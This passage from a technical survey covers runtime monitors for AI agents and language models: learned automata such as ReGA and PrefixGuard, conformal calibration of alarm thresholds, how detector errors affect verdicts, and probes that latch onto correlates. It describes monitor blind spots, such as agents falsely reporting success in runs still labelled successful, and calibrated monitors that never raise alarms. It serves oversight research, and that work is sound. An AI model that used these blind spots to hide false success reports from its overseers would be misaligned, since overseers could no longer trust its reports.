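| 1, 2, 1 | 2.4 | 0.68 | 3.08 | harmless |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 1.83 | harmful |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.9 | 1.20 | 3.10 | harmless |

The last text was recently in the most dangerous state but gets a higher total than the second text, and one more token in state 1 would remove state 3 from the window. The transition scores also measure how common a transition is rather than whether a rule permits it. If harmless texts leave a state in ten equally common ways, each of those transitions scores only 0.1. An honest agent that works in an unusual way could therefore get a low score without breaking any rule.

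Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on six open models with about seven billion parameters each. Its average AUC was 0.975 for requests and 0.985 for whole conversations. For requests, the AUC fell to 0.920 with state scores alone and 0.865 with transition scores alone, so the order of states added useful information.

The test texts came from the same two collections as the training texts, one harmless and one harmful, so differences in style may have helped ReGA tell them apart. Results on other collections were good but less consistent. With the threshold that gave the best training accuracy, ReGA correctly classified 87% of harmful inputs and 97% of harmless ones, averaged over models and datasets, but only 53% of harmful inputs for the model Koala.

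With a window of three states, the published scoring formula can't give a total above 5, but the thresholds that Wei and colleagues list for the model Vicuna are 5.34 and 5.27. Their program presumably uses a longer window or a different scale, and anyone who wants to reproduce the work would need to find out which.

ReGA's states also lack names. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to read a cluster's meaning directly. A reviewer can see that a text passed through states 1, 2 and 3 and that most training texts in state 3 were harmful, but can't tell from this whether state 3 responds to weapons, insults or an aggressive tone.

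### Learning events from the way a run ends

PrefixGuard, by Huang and colleagues, learns from even fewer labels. It trains on records of agents' runs, with one success or failure label for each whole run and none for individual steps. It reads the agents' actions and the responses to them, not their activations.

Fixed code arranges each step into a record with fields such as the action, the tool, its arguments and the result. Before training, a language model proposes how to fill these fields, and it is not used again. PrefixGuard then counts the words and word pairs in each record, giving more weight to rarer ones, and a small network assigns the step to one of 16 event labels, or 32 for the largest dataset. A recurrent network reads the sequence of labels and estimates the risk that the run will end in failure within the next H steps, where H is the warning horizon.

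The training target comes from the run's ending. If a run fails after 20 steps and H is 3, steps 17 to 20 count as "failure is near" and all earlier steps do not, even if the fatal mistake came at step 5. Both networks train together, so the labels group steps in whatever way helps predict failure. An extra term in the training objective rewards confident labels and penalises giving every step the same label.

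Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on more than 62,000 runs from four benchmarks, which cover web browsing, customer service, tasks with agent skills and work in a command-line terminal. Using conformal calibration on successful runs, they set each alarm threshold so that about 10% of such runs would trigger a false alarm. Averaged over the warning horizons, PrefixGuard's detection rate ranged from 56.1% of failed runs in web browsing to 93.0% in customer service. The actual false-alarm rate in customer service was between 10.8% and 13.1%.

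Recall can be misleading because an alarm just before the end of a run still counts as a detection. A simple anomaly detector caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it raised the alarm. PrefixGuard's alarms came with an average of 15% to 39% of the run remaining, depending on the benchmark. All the test tasks also appeared in the training data, so these figures may not carry over to new tasks or agents.

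Huang and colleagues also trained a network that averages the text features of all steps so far, ignoring their order. It ranked risky moments better than PrefixGuard in 15 of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. PrefixGuard's advantage was mainly at short horizons. A monitor can often recognise an agent that is likely to fail from what its run contains, even without the order of the steps, whereas the test rule depends on the order of events.

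### Merging histories with similar risks

PrefixGuard also builds an automaton that people can inspect. It first arranges the training runs in a tree, where runs share a path until their event labels differ. Each node stands for one history, such as "e3, then e7, then e7". The algorithm counts how often each history occurred and how often failure was near when it did.

It then merges histories with similar failure rates. Two histories u and v, which occurred n_u and n_v times, may share a state if their rates differ by no more than

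1.36 × (1/√n_u + 1/√n_v)

The two histories must also pass the same test after every next event they share. Suppose failure was near in 10% of cases for one history and 30% for the other, a difference of 0.20. If each history occurred 100 times, the limit is 0.27 and they can merge, but at 1,000 times each the limit falls to 0.09 and they stay separate.

Rare histories merge easily because there is too little evidence to distinguish them, which is a problem for a rule about unusual behaviour. For example, if agents seldom report success after a registered failure, that history may end up in the same state as ordinary debugging.

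The resulting automata were small, averaging 5.0 to 32.3 states depending on the benchmark and horizon. Huang and colleagues compared them with the recurrent networks by AUPRC, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. On average, the automata kept 90.9% of the networks' AUPRC.

### What discrete events cost in accuracy

A recurrent network that reads the text features directly, without event labels, did slightly better than PrefixGuard's, with an average AUPRC 0.36 to 2.38 points higher, depending on the benchmark. This difference comes from passing everything through a small set of events. The step to the automaton loses more, because the automaton receives only the most likely label instead of the probability for each label that PrefixGuard's network receives.

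The benchmark on agent skills shows the loss at each stage:

| Predictor and input | AUPRC, failure within 3 steps | AUPRC, failure within 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, full text features | 0.625 | 0.822 |
| Recurrent network, event probabilities | 0.591 | 0.808 |
| Same network, most likely event only | 0.556 | 0.805 |
| Automaton, most likely event only | 0.506 | 0.751 |

For comparison, guessing would score about 0.09 in the first column and 0.51 in the second.

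An automaton can also rank risks fairly well and still be useless as an alarm. At the 32-step horizon, the recurrent network detected 55% of failed runs, while the automata detected none. The riskiest state in one automaton appeared in 36 of 301 successful runs, or 12%. Raising an alarm in that state would have exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms, so the method set the threshold too high for the automaton to ever raise one. The same happened with every automaton for web browsing. The average of 90.9% does not reflect this, because AUPRC measures only ranking.

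Stricter merging mostly solved the problem, reducing the number of silent automata on the skills benchmark from 13 to 1. However, the average size of the automata grew from 10–14 states to 80–158, which makes them much harder to read.

### Giving the symbols names

PrefixGuard's events, unlike GAVEL's, start without names, so a policy cannot mention e5 until someone decides what e5 means.

Huang and colleagues labelled the events by hand using calibration runs, before looking at any test examples. For customer service, they classed seven events as "read" (looking something up or taking in a request) and one event, e5, as "write" (changing something or proposing a remedy). They then wrote a rule requiring a read between any two writes.

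In one run, an agent was helping a customer whose phone could not send picture messages. These were its first six steps:

| Step | Tool | Learned event | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reset_apn_settings | e0 | other |
| 2 | reboot_device | e5 | write |
| 3 | toggle_data | e12 | other |
| 4 | enable_roaming | e10 | other |
| 5 | can_send_mms | e5 | write |
| 6 | check_wifi_calling_status | e0 | other |

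The monitor reports a violation at step 5, the second e5. But the call at that step, `can_send_mms`, only checks whether the phone can send picture messages, so it should be grouped with the reads. Going by the tools' names, steps 1 to 4 all change the phone, and the agent had already broken the rule at step 2. The run does violate the rule, but the monitor reports it three steps late and because of a mislabelled call. In another run, the same labels could flag an agent that reboots the phone and then properly checks the result.

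Renaming e5 would not fix this, because the event covers both rebooting and checking. Training favoured separating the two only if that helped to predict failure. The rule still raised the automaton's AUPRC for predicting failure from 0.457 to 0.510. A rule over events that mix different actions can therefore be a useful warning of failure even if it is unreliable for checking compliance.

Before using learned events in the test rule, an engineer should count what each one contains, using runs with known answers. The counts below are invented.

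| Learned event | Genuine pass | Registered failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| e3 | 2 | 150 | 8 |
| e7 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| e9 | 108 | 10 | 382 |

If f means e3, 94% of its detections are correct and it catches 75% of registered failures. If f means "e3 or e7", it catches 95% of them, but only 63% of its detections are correct. Event e7 includes both passes and failures, and no choice of name can separate them. The engineer would have to retrain with separate labels for passes and failures or use a separate detector for f.

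The names also have to be checked after every retraining, because the numbering of events and states is specific to each trained model. Retraining can even change when an alarm occurs. In one terminal run where an agent kept refusing to act, two automata that differed only in their random starting values raised an alarm at the first step, and a third did so only when the run ended.

An automaton's states are no easier to interpret than its events. Huang and colleagues had AI agents review 500 failed runs alongside the runs' paths through the automata. In 113 runs, the agent being reviewed fixed one problem but left another unsolved. In 70 of those 113, the path did not distinguish the relevant conditions, and the reviewers needed the original text to tell what was missing.

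### Checking written rules on a learned automaton

In another study, Huang and colleagues avoided the naming problem by taking facts directly from the tool records. They examined 359 customer-service runs in a simulated shop. The benchmark counted 265 of them as successes and 94 as failures. People wrote five rules requiring, for example, that an order's status permit the requested change and that a refund go to an allowed payment method.

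The researchers attached the facts about each tool call to the matching transition in PrefixGuard's automaton. They combined this automaton with a monitor for each rule, so each combined state contained a learned state and the monitor's memory. They then used model checking, in which a program explores every reachable combined state. This search can join parts of different runs into a path that no agent took, so they checked each violation against the original record.

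Violations occurred in 21 of the 265 successful runs and 19 of the 94 failed ones. In one task, a customer wanted to return some items and exchange a pair of boots from the same order, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. One agent requested the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. Another made the exchange first, and the software then rejected its return request. Both agents broke the rule about order status, but only the second got the customer the exchange.

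Many of the violations were therefore attempts that the software stopped. But in five of the 21 successful runs, the software rejected nothing, so the tools allowed something the shop's policy forbids.

The study is retrospective, because Huang and colleagues derived the rules from the 94 failures and then applied them to the same set of runs. The count of violations did not depend on the learned automaton, since separate automata compiled from the formulas alone produced the same results for all 1,575 decisions about individual tool calls. PrefixGuard added the location of each violation within the agents' usual course of work.

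The 21 runs also show a limit of learning from outcomes. If a coding agent falsely reports success but the program passes the benchmark's final check, the run is labelled a success. That label gives a learning algorithm no evidence that the false report is a problem, however many such runs are in the training data. Someone has to write the test rule or label the false reports.

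## Setting thresholds and tracing detector errors to the verdict

A detector will sometimes miss an event and sometimes report one that did not happen, whether a person or an algorithm defined the event. Changing the detector's threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. To choose the threshold well, an engineer has to know how each error affects the monitor's verdict.

### Which errors hide violations

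In the test rule, always (r → (¬f S p)), a missed f can hide a violation, and a false f can make the monitor flag an honest report. A missed p also causes a false alarm, because the monitor has no record that the agent fixed the fault.

The formula determines the effect of any error. Rewriting every "a → b" as "¬a ∨ b" turns the test rule into always (¬r ∨ (¬f S p)). An event then helps to satisfy the formula if an even number of negations apply to it, and hinders it if the number is odd.

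| Event | Negations | If the detector misses it | If the detector adds it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0, helps | possible false alarm | possible missed violation |
| f | 1, hinders | possible missed violation | possible false alarm |
| r | 1, hinders | possible missed violation | possible false alarm |

This works because making one part of an "and", "or", "since" or "always" formula true at more steps can never make the formula false, while "not" reverses the direction. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same fact. It rewrites formulas without negations before computing worst-case bounds, because a negation would turn a lower bound into an upper one.

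Some events both help and hinder. Suppose the policy says that when the task ends (e), the agent must report success exactly when the tests have passed cleanly:

always (e → (r ↔ (¬f S p)))

If the detector misses f, the monitor can now overlook a false report of success or flag an agent that was right not to report one. For such a rule, no change of threshold is safe in both cases.

An error also matters only if it occurs at the right point. A false f has no effect if a test run passes before the next report. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) accounts for such details by building a Markov chain, a model of random moves between states, from a classifier's error rates. A standard program then computes the probability that the formula holds.

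A monitor can also lose steps of a trace, misread them, receive them twice or receive them out of order. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) examines which rules are immune to each of these errors. The test rule is immune to repetition, because applying the same update a second time doesn't change the bit again. It is not immune to reordering. If the probe runs on a separate machine and its result arrives late, {f}, {p}, {r} can become {p}, {f}, {r}, and the monitor flags an honest agent.

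### How errors add up over a run

If a detector fires wrongly on 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false event in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

For the test rule, only the steps between the latest pass and a report matter. If the agent reports once, ten steps after the last pass, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Keeping that chance at 1% over 200 relevant steps would require a detector that fires wrongly on only about one step in 20,000.

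Errors at neighbouring tokens are not independent, because the model computes their activations from almost the same text. When the agent reads an old bug report, a detector may fire on every token of the passage. If errors always came in blocks of ten steps, 200 steps would give only 20 independent chances of an error, and the 87% figure would fall to 18%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold however the errors depend on each other. With n steps and an error rate of p per step, the chance of at least one error lies between p and np (or 1, if np is larger). For ten steps at 5%, the chance is between 5% and 50%, and would be 40% if errors were independent. An engineer therefore cannot work out the false-alarm rate per run from the error rate per step alone.

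Dependence matters just as much when two detectors are built to detect the same event. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each flag 5% of compliant runs and 90% of violations.

| Alarm condition | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, possible range | Recall, if independent | Recall, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both detectors fire | 0.25% | 0–5% | 0.81 | 0.80–0.90 |
| either detector fires | 9.75% | 5–10% | 0.99 | 0.90–1.00 |

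If the errors coincide completely, requiring both detectors to fire leaves the false-alarm rate at 5%. Two probes trained on the same examples may come close to this. A probe and a text classifier are a better pair, since *Activation Monitoring* found that their errors were uncorrelated.

### Rare violations

Suppose one run in 10,000 breaks the rule, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million runs would give these results:

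| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violating runs | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 compliant runs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, about 0.9%. Perfect recall would raise this share to 1.0%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%.

Small errors in the estimated false-positive rate also matter at this scale. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), a filter with an estimated rate of 1% is expected to send 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts will receive 750.

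A second check can help, as in Google DeepMind's cascade. If it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. The share of alarms that are true rises from 0.9% to 45%. But if both checks raise false alarms on the same text, such as an old bug report, the second removes far fewer of them.

### Requiring an event to persist

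A simple remedy is to record f only if the detector fires at several consecutive tokens. If the detector fires falsely at 1% of tokens, independently, the probability of three false firings in a row somewhere in 200 tokens is about 0.02%. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists consistency over time among the ways to detect errors in neural networks that interpret sensor data.

The gain from requiring a streak of firings disappears if false firings come in bursts of ten tokens and every burst is long enough to pass. The engineer should measure how long false bursts last on compliant runs and require a longer streak. Requiring a streak also delays the event and lowers recall, because the detector must fire at every token of the streak. It always misses a failure that shows up at only one token.

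### Calibrating on whole runs

A more reliable method makes no assumptions about tokens and gives each run a single score. Because f hinders the test rule, raising f's threshold can remove alarms but never add any. Each run therefore has a cut-off, which serves as its score, and the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the threshold is below that cut-off.

This cut-off is the highest detector score between any report of success and the last passing test before it. If no test has passed, the looser version of the rule counts from the start of the task. Suppose the detector gives 0.7 at step 1, a test run passes at step 2, the detector gives 0.3 and 0.4 at steps 3 and 4, and the agent reports success at step 5, where the score is 0.2. The cut-off is 0.4, because the 0.7 came before the pass and so doesn't count.

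Split conformal calibration turns these cut-offs into a threshold:

1. Collect n compliant runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Compute each run's cut-off and sort the values from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the permitted false-alarm rate α, and calculate k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the k-th lowest value as the threshold. If k is greater than n, no threshold can give the guarantee.

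With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. A new compliant run brings the total to 100. If all orders of the 100 runs are equally likely, an assumption called exchangeability, the new run is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It causes an alarm only if its cut-off is among the five highest, so the probability of an alarm is at most 5%. Exchangeability holds if all the runs come independently from the same source.

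The guarantee needs no assumption about the detector's accuracy or about dependence between steps within a run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies the same method to the highest score in each robot run. The paper notes that the false-alarm probability is less than 1/(n + 1) below α, so the actual rate stays close to the permitted one.

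However, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 runs, the true rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so an unlucky engineer could get 9%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this average guarantee with a stricter one, which keeps the true rate within the limit for all but a small share of calibration sets. Gao also uses the stricter kind. Under it, a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 runs. If the threshold is the highest of the 59 scores, the true rate exceeds 5% only when none of the runs comes from the highest-scoring 5% of compliant runs. The chance of that is 0.95^59, which is just under 5%.

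| Permitted false-alarm rate | Minimum runs, average guarantee | Minimum runs, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 30,000 |

The last row is roughly what a monitor needs when only one run in 10,000 breaks the rule.

These guarantees don't cover recall. With the minimum number of runs, the threshold equals the highest cut-off in the calibration set, so the monitor may catch few violations. Monitors with only a few possible scores can also fail to raise any alarms, as some of PrefixGuard's automata did. In a further test by Huang and colleagues, 25 of 48 trained monitors never raised an alarm at a nominal limit of 10%.

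### From calibrated events to a calibrated verdict

The same method can protect recall instead. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, monitor robots by comparing camera images with reference images. A network turns each image into a vector, and an event such as "at the goal" occurs when the current vector is close enough to the reference vector. People write the temporal rule in terms of these events.

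To set the distance limit, Kapoor and colleagues take from each calibration run the greatest distance among frames where the event is true. They sort these distances and use the k-th lowest as the limit, with k chosen so that the detector has a probability of at least 1 − α of finding every true occurrence in a new run. Compared with the threshold that gave the best F1, this limit raised recall for one event from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79 in a simple driving simulation with α = 10%.

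This guarantee covers one event, not the verdict. If a rule needs three detectors and each makes an error on at most 5% of runs, the separate guarantees ensure only that the whole event trace is correct on at least 85% of runs, though the true figure may be higher.

A monitor can also score well on a temporal rule when it detects the underlying events poorly. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' tests on real robot data, the detector for releasing an object had a precision of only 0.16, yet the monitor got the order of gripping and releasing right in all 15 episodes. The rule was "the robot grips and later releases". Detecting either event can only help satisfy this rule, and all 15 episodes did satisfy it, so false detections could not have produced a wrong verdict. Even a detector that fired on every frame would have satisfied the rule. A fair test also needs episodes that break the rule.

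Lindemann and colleagues calibrate the verdict directly. Their monitor predicts a system's future states and computes the robustness of a signal temporal logic (STL) formula on the prediction. For each calibration run, they subtract the true robustness from the predicted robustness to measure how over-optimistic the prediction was. The k-th smallest difference, C, becomes a safety margin, and the monitor clears a run only if its predicted robustness exceeds C. The probability that a run is cleared and then violates the formula is at most δ, which plays the role of α.

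The method was tested on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. Calibration used 5,680 runs, with δ set to 5%. In 96 of 100 test runs, the prediction was too optimistic by no more than C. None of the runs that the monitor cleared broke the altitude rule.

A second version instead bounded the error at each of the 200 future steps. To keep the total at 5%, each step could use only 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The resulting margins were wider, but they helped show which part of a formula might fail. For a simulated car, Lindemann and colleagues had only 200 calibration runs, so they used only the direct method. An engineer with few runs should likewise calibrate one score for the whole rule instead of a separate threshold for every event and step.

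### Calibrated monitors for language models

Schirmer and colleagues applied a single threshold to every step of a language model's output and raised an alarm the first time a score crossed it. On mathematics problems, the scores came from a separate model trained to judge each step of a solution. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. Correct alarms came about halfway through the solution on average, earlier than those from a more complex method based on repeated statistical tests. One version of that method caught more wrong answers at strict false-alarm limits, but it exceeded the limit for one of the two models tested.

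The quality of the signal mattered more. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate model's scores with the lowest token probability in each step, the detection rate fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%. They did not test probes on activations.

Gao did, with less encouraging results. In one experiment, monitors had to predict whether an agent running Qwen2.5-7B would carry out an attacker's instruction it had just read in a tool result. Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor. This unit suits a system that retries its tasks, but other systems would need a different one.

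One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92 for single attempts. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Both results are possible because AUC averages over all thresholds, while the threshold for 5% false alarms depends on the few highest-scoring safe cases. Gao had required 40 positive cases in advance, two more than the test had, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

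Two other monitors, one using activations alone and one adding information from the text, had thresholds meant for 10% false alarms but raised them on 18.7% and 20.0% of 75 test cases. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. Another benchmark had only 23 calibration cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence. The monitor therefore raised no alarms there, and Gao did not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

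Activations did help on two other tasks. At the 5% limit, adding them to information from the text raised detection of high-stakes prompts from 38% to 64%, and detection of requests that a model would refuse from 61% to 72%. Both monitors stayed within the limit on test data, but neither reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had set in advance as the minimum.

### When deployment differs from calibration

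Conformal guarantees hold only if the calibration runs resemble the runs in use. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs are long and 90% are short, and the engineer sets a 5% limit on false alarms. If every run above the threshold is long, the monitor flags half of the long runs and none of the short ones. If half the runs in use are long, the false-alarm rate rises to 25%, although neither the detector nor the agent has changed.

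New tasks also violate the assumption. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates monitors for robots on familiar tasks and acknowledges that the guarantee holds only approximately on unseen ones. An engineer monitoring a coding agent would face the same problem when the agent works with a new programming language or testing tool.

One remedy is to weight the calibration runs. In the example, each long run would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each short run 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so the weighted calibration set would match the mix of runs in deployment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, combine such weights with learned STL formulas. They estimate the weights by comparing calibration data with a small amount of deployment data. The guarantee depends on accurate weights, and weighting cannot help with a kind of run that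 is missing from the calibration set.

Another remedy is to raise the threshold in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method that widens the safety margin enough to cover any shift up to a chosen size, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. The engineer must choose that size before knowing how deployment will differ. The guarantee no longer holds if the actual shift is larger, but choosing too large a size makes the monitor too cautious to be useful.

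### Monitors that track probabilities

A monitor can keep a probability for each state of its automaton instead of turning each score into a yes-or-no event. The usual tool is a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between unseen states with known probabilities and produces observations that depend on the state. The monitor updates the probability of every state after each observation, a process called filtering.

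For the test rule, suppose that 2% of steps contain a newly registered failure. The detector fires on 90% of those steps and on 5% of the others. The probability that it fires at a given step is

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

If the detector fires, the probability that the step contained no failure is 0.049/0.067, or about 0.73. If it does not fire, that probability is 0.931/0.933, or about 0.998. The automaton is in "clear" only if no step since the latest pass contained a failure, so the monitor multiplies the probabilities for those steps. A pass in the tool log resets the product to 1.

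| Step | Observation | Probability of "clear" | Probability of "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a test run passes | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | detector silent | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 3 | detector fires | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | detector fires | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 5 | agent reports success, detector silent | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The ordinary automaton would report a violation at step 5 without a probability. This monitor gives a probability of 47%, and the engineer decides whether that justifies an alarm. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability exceeds 10%.

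The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent, given what happened at each step. If an old bug report makes the detector fire at three steps in a row, the probability of "blocked" rises to 27%, then 47%, then 61%, although the second and third firings add no new evidence. Treating all steps that read the same text as one observation reduces this problem.

The probability of a failure after one firing also depends on the assumed failure rate. It is 15% if 1% of steps contain a failure and 49% if 5% do. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) therefore defines models whose starting and transition probabilities are known only within a range.

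Researchers first used this approach to fill gaps in traces. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes Runtime Verification with State Estimation, a framework that sometimes turns monitoring off to save computing resources. It uses a hidden Markov model to estimate what happened during each gap and update the probabilities of the automaton's states. The original algorithm was slow, especially when a run had many gaps, because it repeatedly multiplied large matrices.

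In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, Van der Maas and Junges (2025) move this work to the design stage. Their program builds a finite automaton that raises an alarm exactly when the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. They prove that even checking such an automaton for errors is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The automaton is correct only for the given hidden Markov model, so wrong error rates in the model would still lead to wrong alarms.

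Other systems handle missing events but not misread ones. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) describes a Mars rover that is due to receive a message every 30 minutes. In its normal state, 90% of messages are routine pings and the rest change its speed or stop it. If a message goes missing, the monitor assigns a probability of 90% to the rover still being in its normal state. But it treats every message that arrives as certain. This approach would suit a gap in the tool log better than a detector for f that sometimes fires by mistake.

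A monitor can also track uncertainty without probabilities. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) represent unknown inputs as symbols in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*. If the detector's output at step 3 is inconclusive, the monitor could write x for "f occurred at step 3" and store the bit as ¬x. A pass at step 4 sets the bit to 1 whatever x is. If the agent instead reports success at step 4, the verdict is "violated if x". Stated assumptions can settle such cases. For example, if failures can only follow a test run and no tests ran at step 3, then x is false and the report is allowed.

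An engineer can also combine probabilities with conformal calibration. The engineer uses the highest probability of "blocked" at any report as the run's score, and sets the threshold from compliant runs as before. The false-alarm guarantee then holds even if the assumed rates of 2%, 90% and 5% are wrong, provided the calibration runs still resemble those in use. But wrong rates can lower recall, which the engineer has to measure on runs with known violations.

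## Testing a learned mapping and recognising its failures

A threshold calibrated on compliant runs limits false alarms even if the detector responds to the wrong thing. Suppose a probe for f actually responds to long error listings. It could stay within a 5% limit on false alarms and catch most planted failures, yet miss every failure that a new testing tool reports in a single line. Test data from the same source as the training data would not reveal this, because long listings and failures occur together in both. The engineer needs cases where detecting f and detecting long listings would give different results, such as failures reported in a single line.

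### Detectors that learn a correlate

Training rewards a detector for using any pattern that accompanies the label, and some of GateWatch's rules may use topics in this way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this problem in earlier studies that had used probes as evidence that language models distinguish tests from real use. Test prompts, unlike real requests, usually look like exam questions, so a probe could succeed by recognising the layout.

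Devbunova varied purpose and layout separately. The last two columns give the share of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests.

| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | exam | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | test | free | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Requests from real users | use | free | 0.0% | 0.0% |
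| User requests rewritten as exam questions | use | exam | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe was trained only on the first and third groups, where purpose and layout coincide, and it learned to detect layout rather than purpose. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the probe.

Training on all four groups largely solved the problem, but the test prompts came from the same four groups. The second probe may have learned to recognise each group's source, so its 7.2% error does not show that it would recognise a fifth kind of test.

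Lie detectors have similar weaknesses. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave eight existing probes three tests, each of which sets truth against one suspected correlate:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model finds a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, without telling the model to say it.
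- **Compliance.** The model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe trained on simple facts and on answers that conflict with instructions passed them all. Since the same team designed the tests and the new probe, that probe may still depend on an untested correlate.

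*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more direct control, which tests probes on responses that state no answer and so contain no lie. The probes still distinguished models instructed to be honest from models instructed to deceive. A high score on that distinction therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

For event f, the engineer can write test outputs in matched sets that vary one thing at a time. The scores below are invented.

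| | Latest run fails | Latest run passes |
|---|---|---|
| Output also quotes an old failure | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Output quotes no old failure | 0.85 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the detector is right in the bottom row but fires on both outputs in the top row, because it detects mentions of failure rather than new failures. If 5% of passing outputs quote an old failure, an ordinary test set would show a false-positive rate of about 5% and a high AUC, so the fault would look like random error.

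The engineer should count a pair as correct only if the detector is right about both members. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses pairs of simulated worlds in which two paths swap roles, so the path that leads to a reward in one world is a dead end in the other. A probe that follows a constant cue gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is right half the time but never right about both members of a pair.

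Matched pairs can also reveal information that ordinary probes miss. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looks for intermediate results inside models. On Qwen2.5-7B, minimal pairs scored 0.85, while the standard method scored at most 0.27. Large differences between questions can hide a small signal, and comparing matched pairs cancels out those differences.

### Correct verdicts from wrong events

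A team without event labels can train the detectors on verdicts. The rule stays fixed, and training adjusts the detectors until the monitor's verdicts match the known ones. This is a form of neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. A characteristic fault of this approach is the reasoning shortcut, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines as a system predicting the right labels and obeying the rules while giving its concepts the wrong meanings. This can happen even if the rules are complete and the data contain no errors.

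Suppose the training rule forbids the agent from reporting success after it has registered either a failing test (f) or a security warning (w):

always (r → ¬once (f ∨ w))

The formula is symmetric in f and w, so a monitor whose detectors have swapped the two still gives the right verdict on every run. The team then uses the same detectors for the test rule, always (r → (¬f S p)).

| True trace | Trace with f and w exchanged | Training rule, either trace | Test rule, true trace | Test rule, exchanged trace |
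|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p}, {r} | {p}, {r} | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| {p}, {f}, {r} | {p}, {w}, {r} | violated | violated | allowed |
| {p}, {w}, {r} | {p}, {f}, {r} | violated | allowed | violated |
| {f}, {p}, {r} | {w}, {p}, {r} | violated | allowed | allowed |

The monitor now misses a false report in the second row and flags an honest one in the third. More training runs under the first rule would not have helped, because accuracy alone cannot separate right meanings from wrong ones if both lead to the correct label (*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, 2023). *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective, so training can end in one with no sign of error until later. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) links shortcuts to poor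 performance on data unlike the training data.

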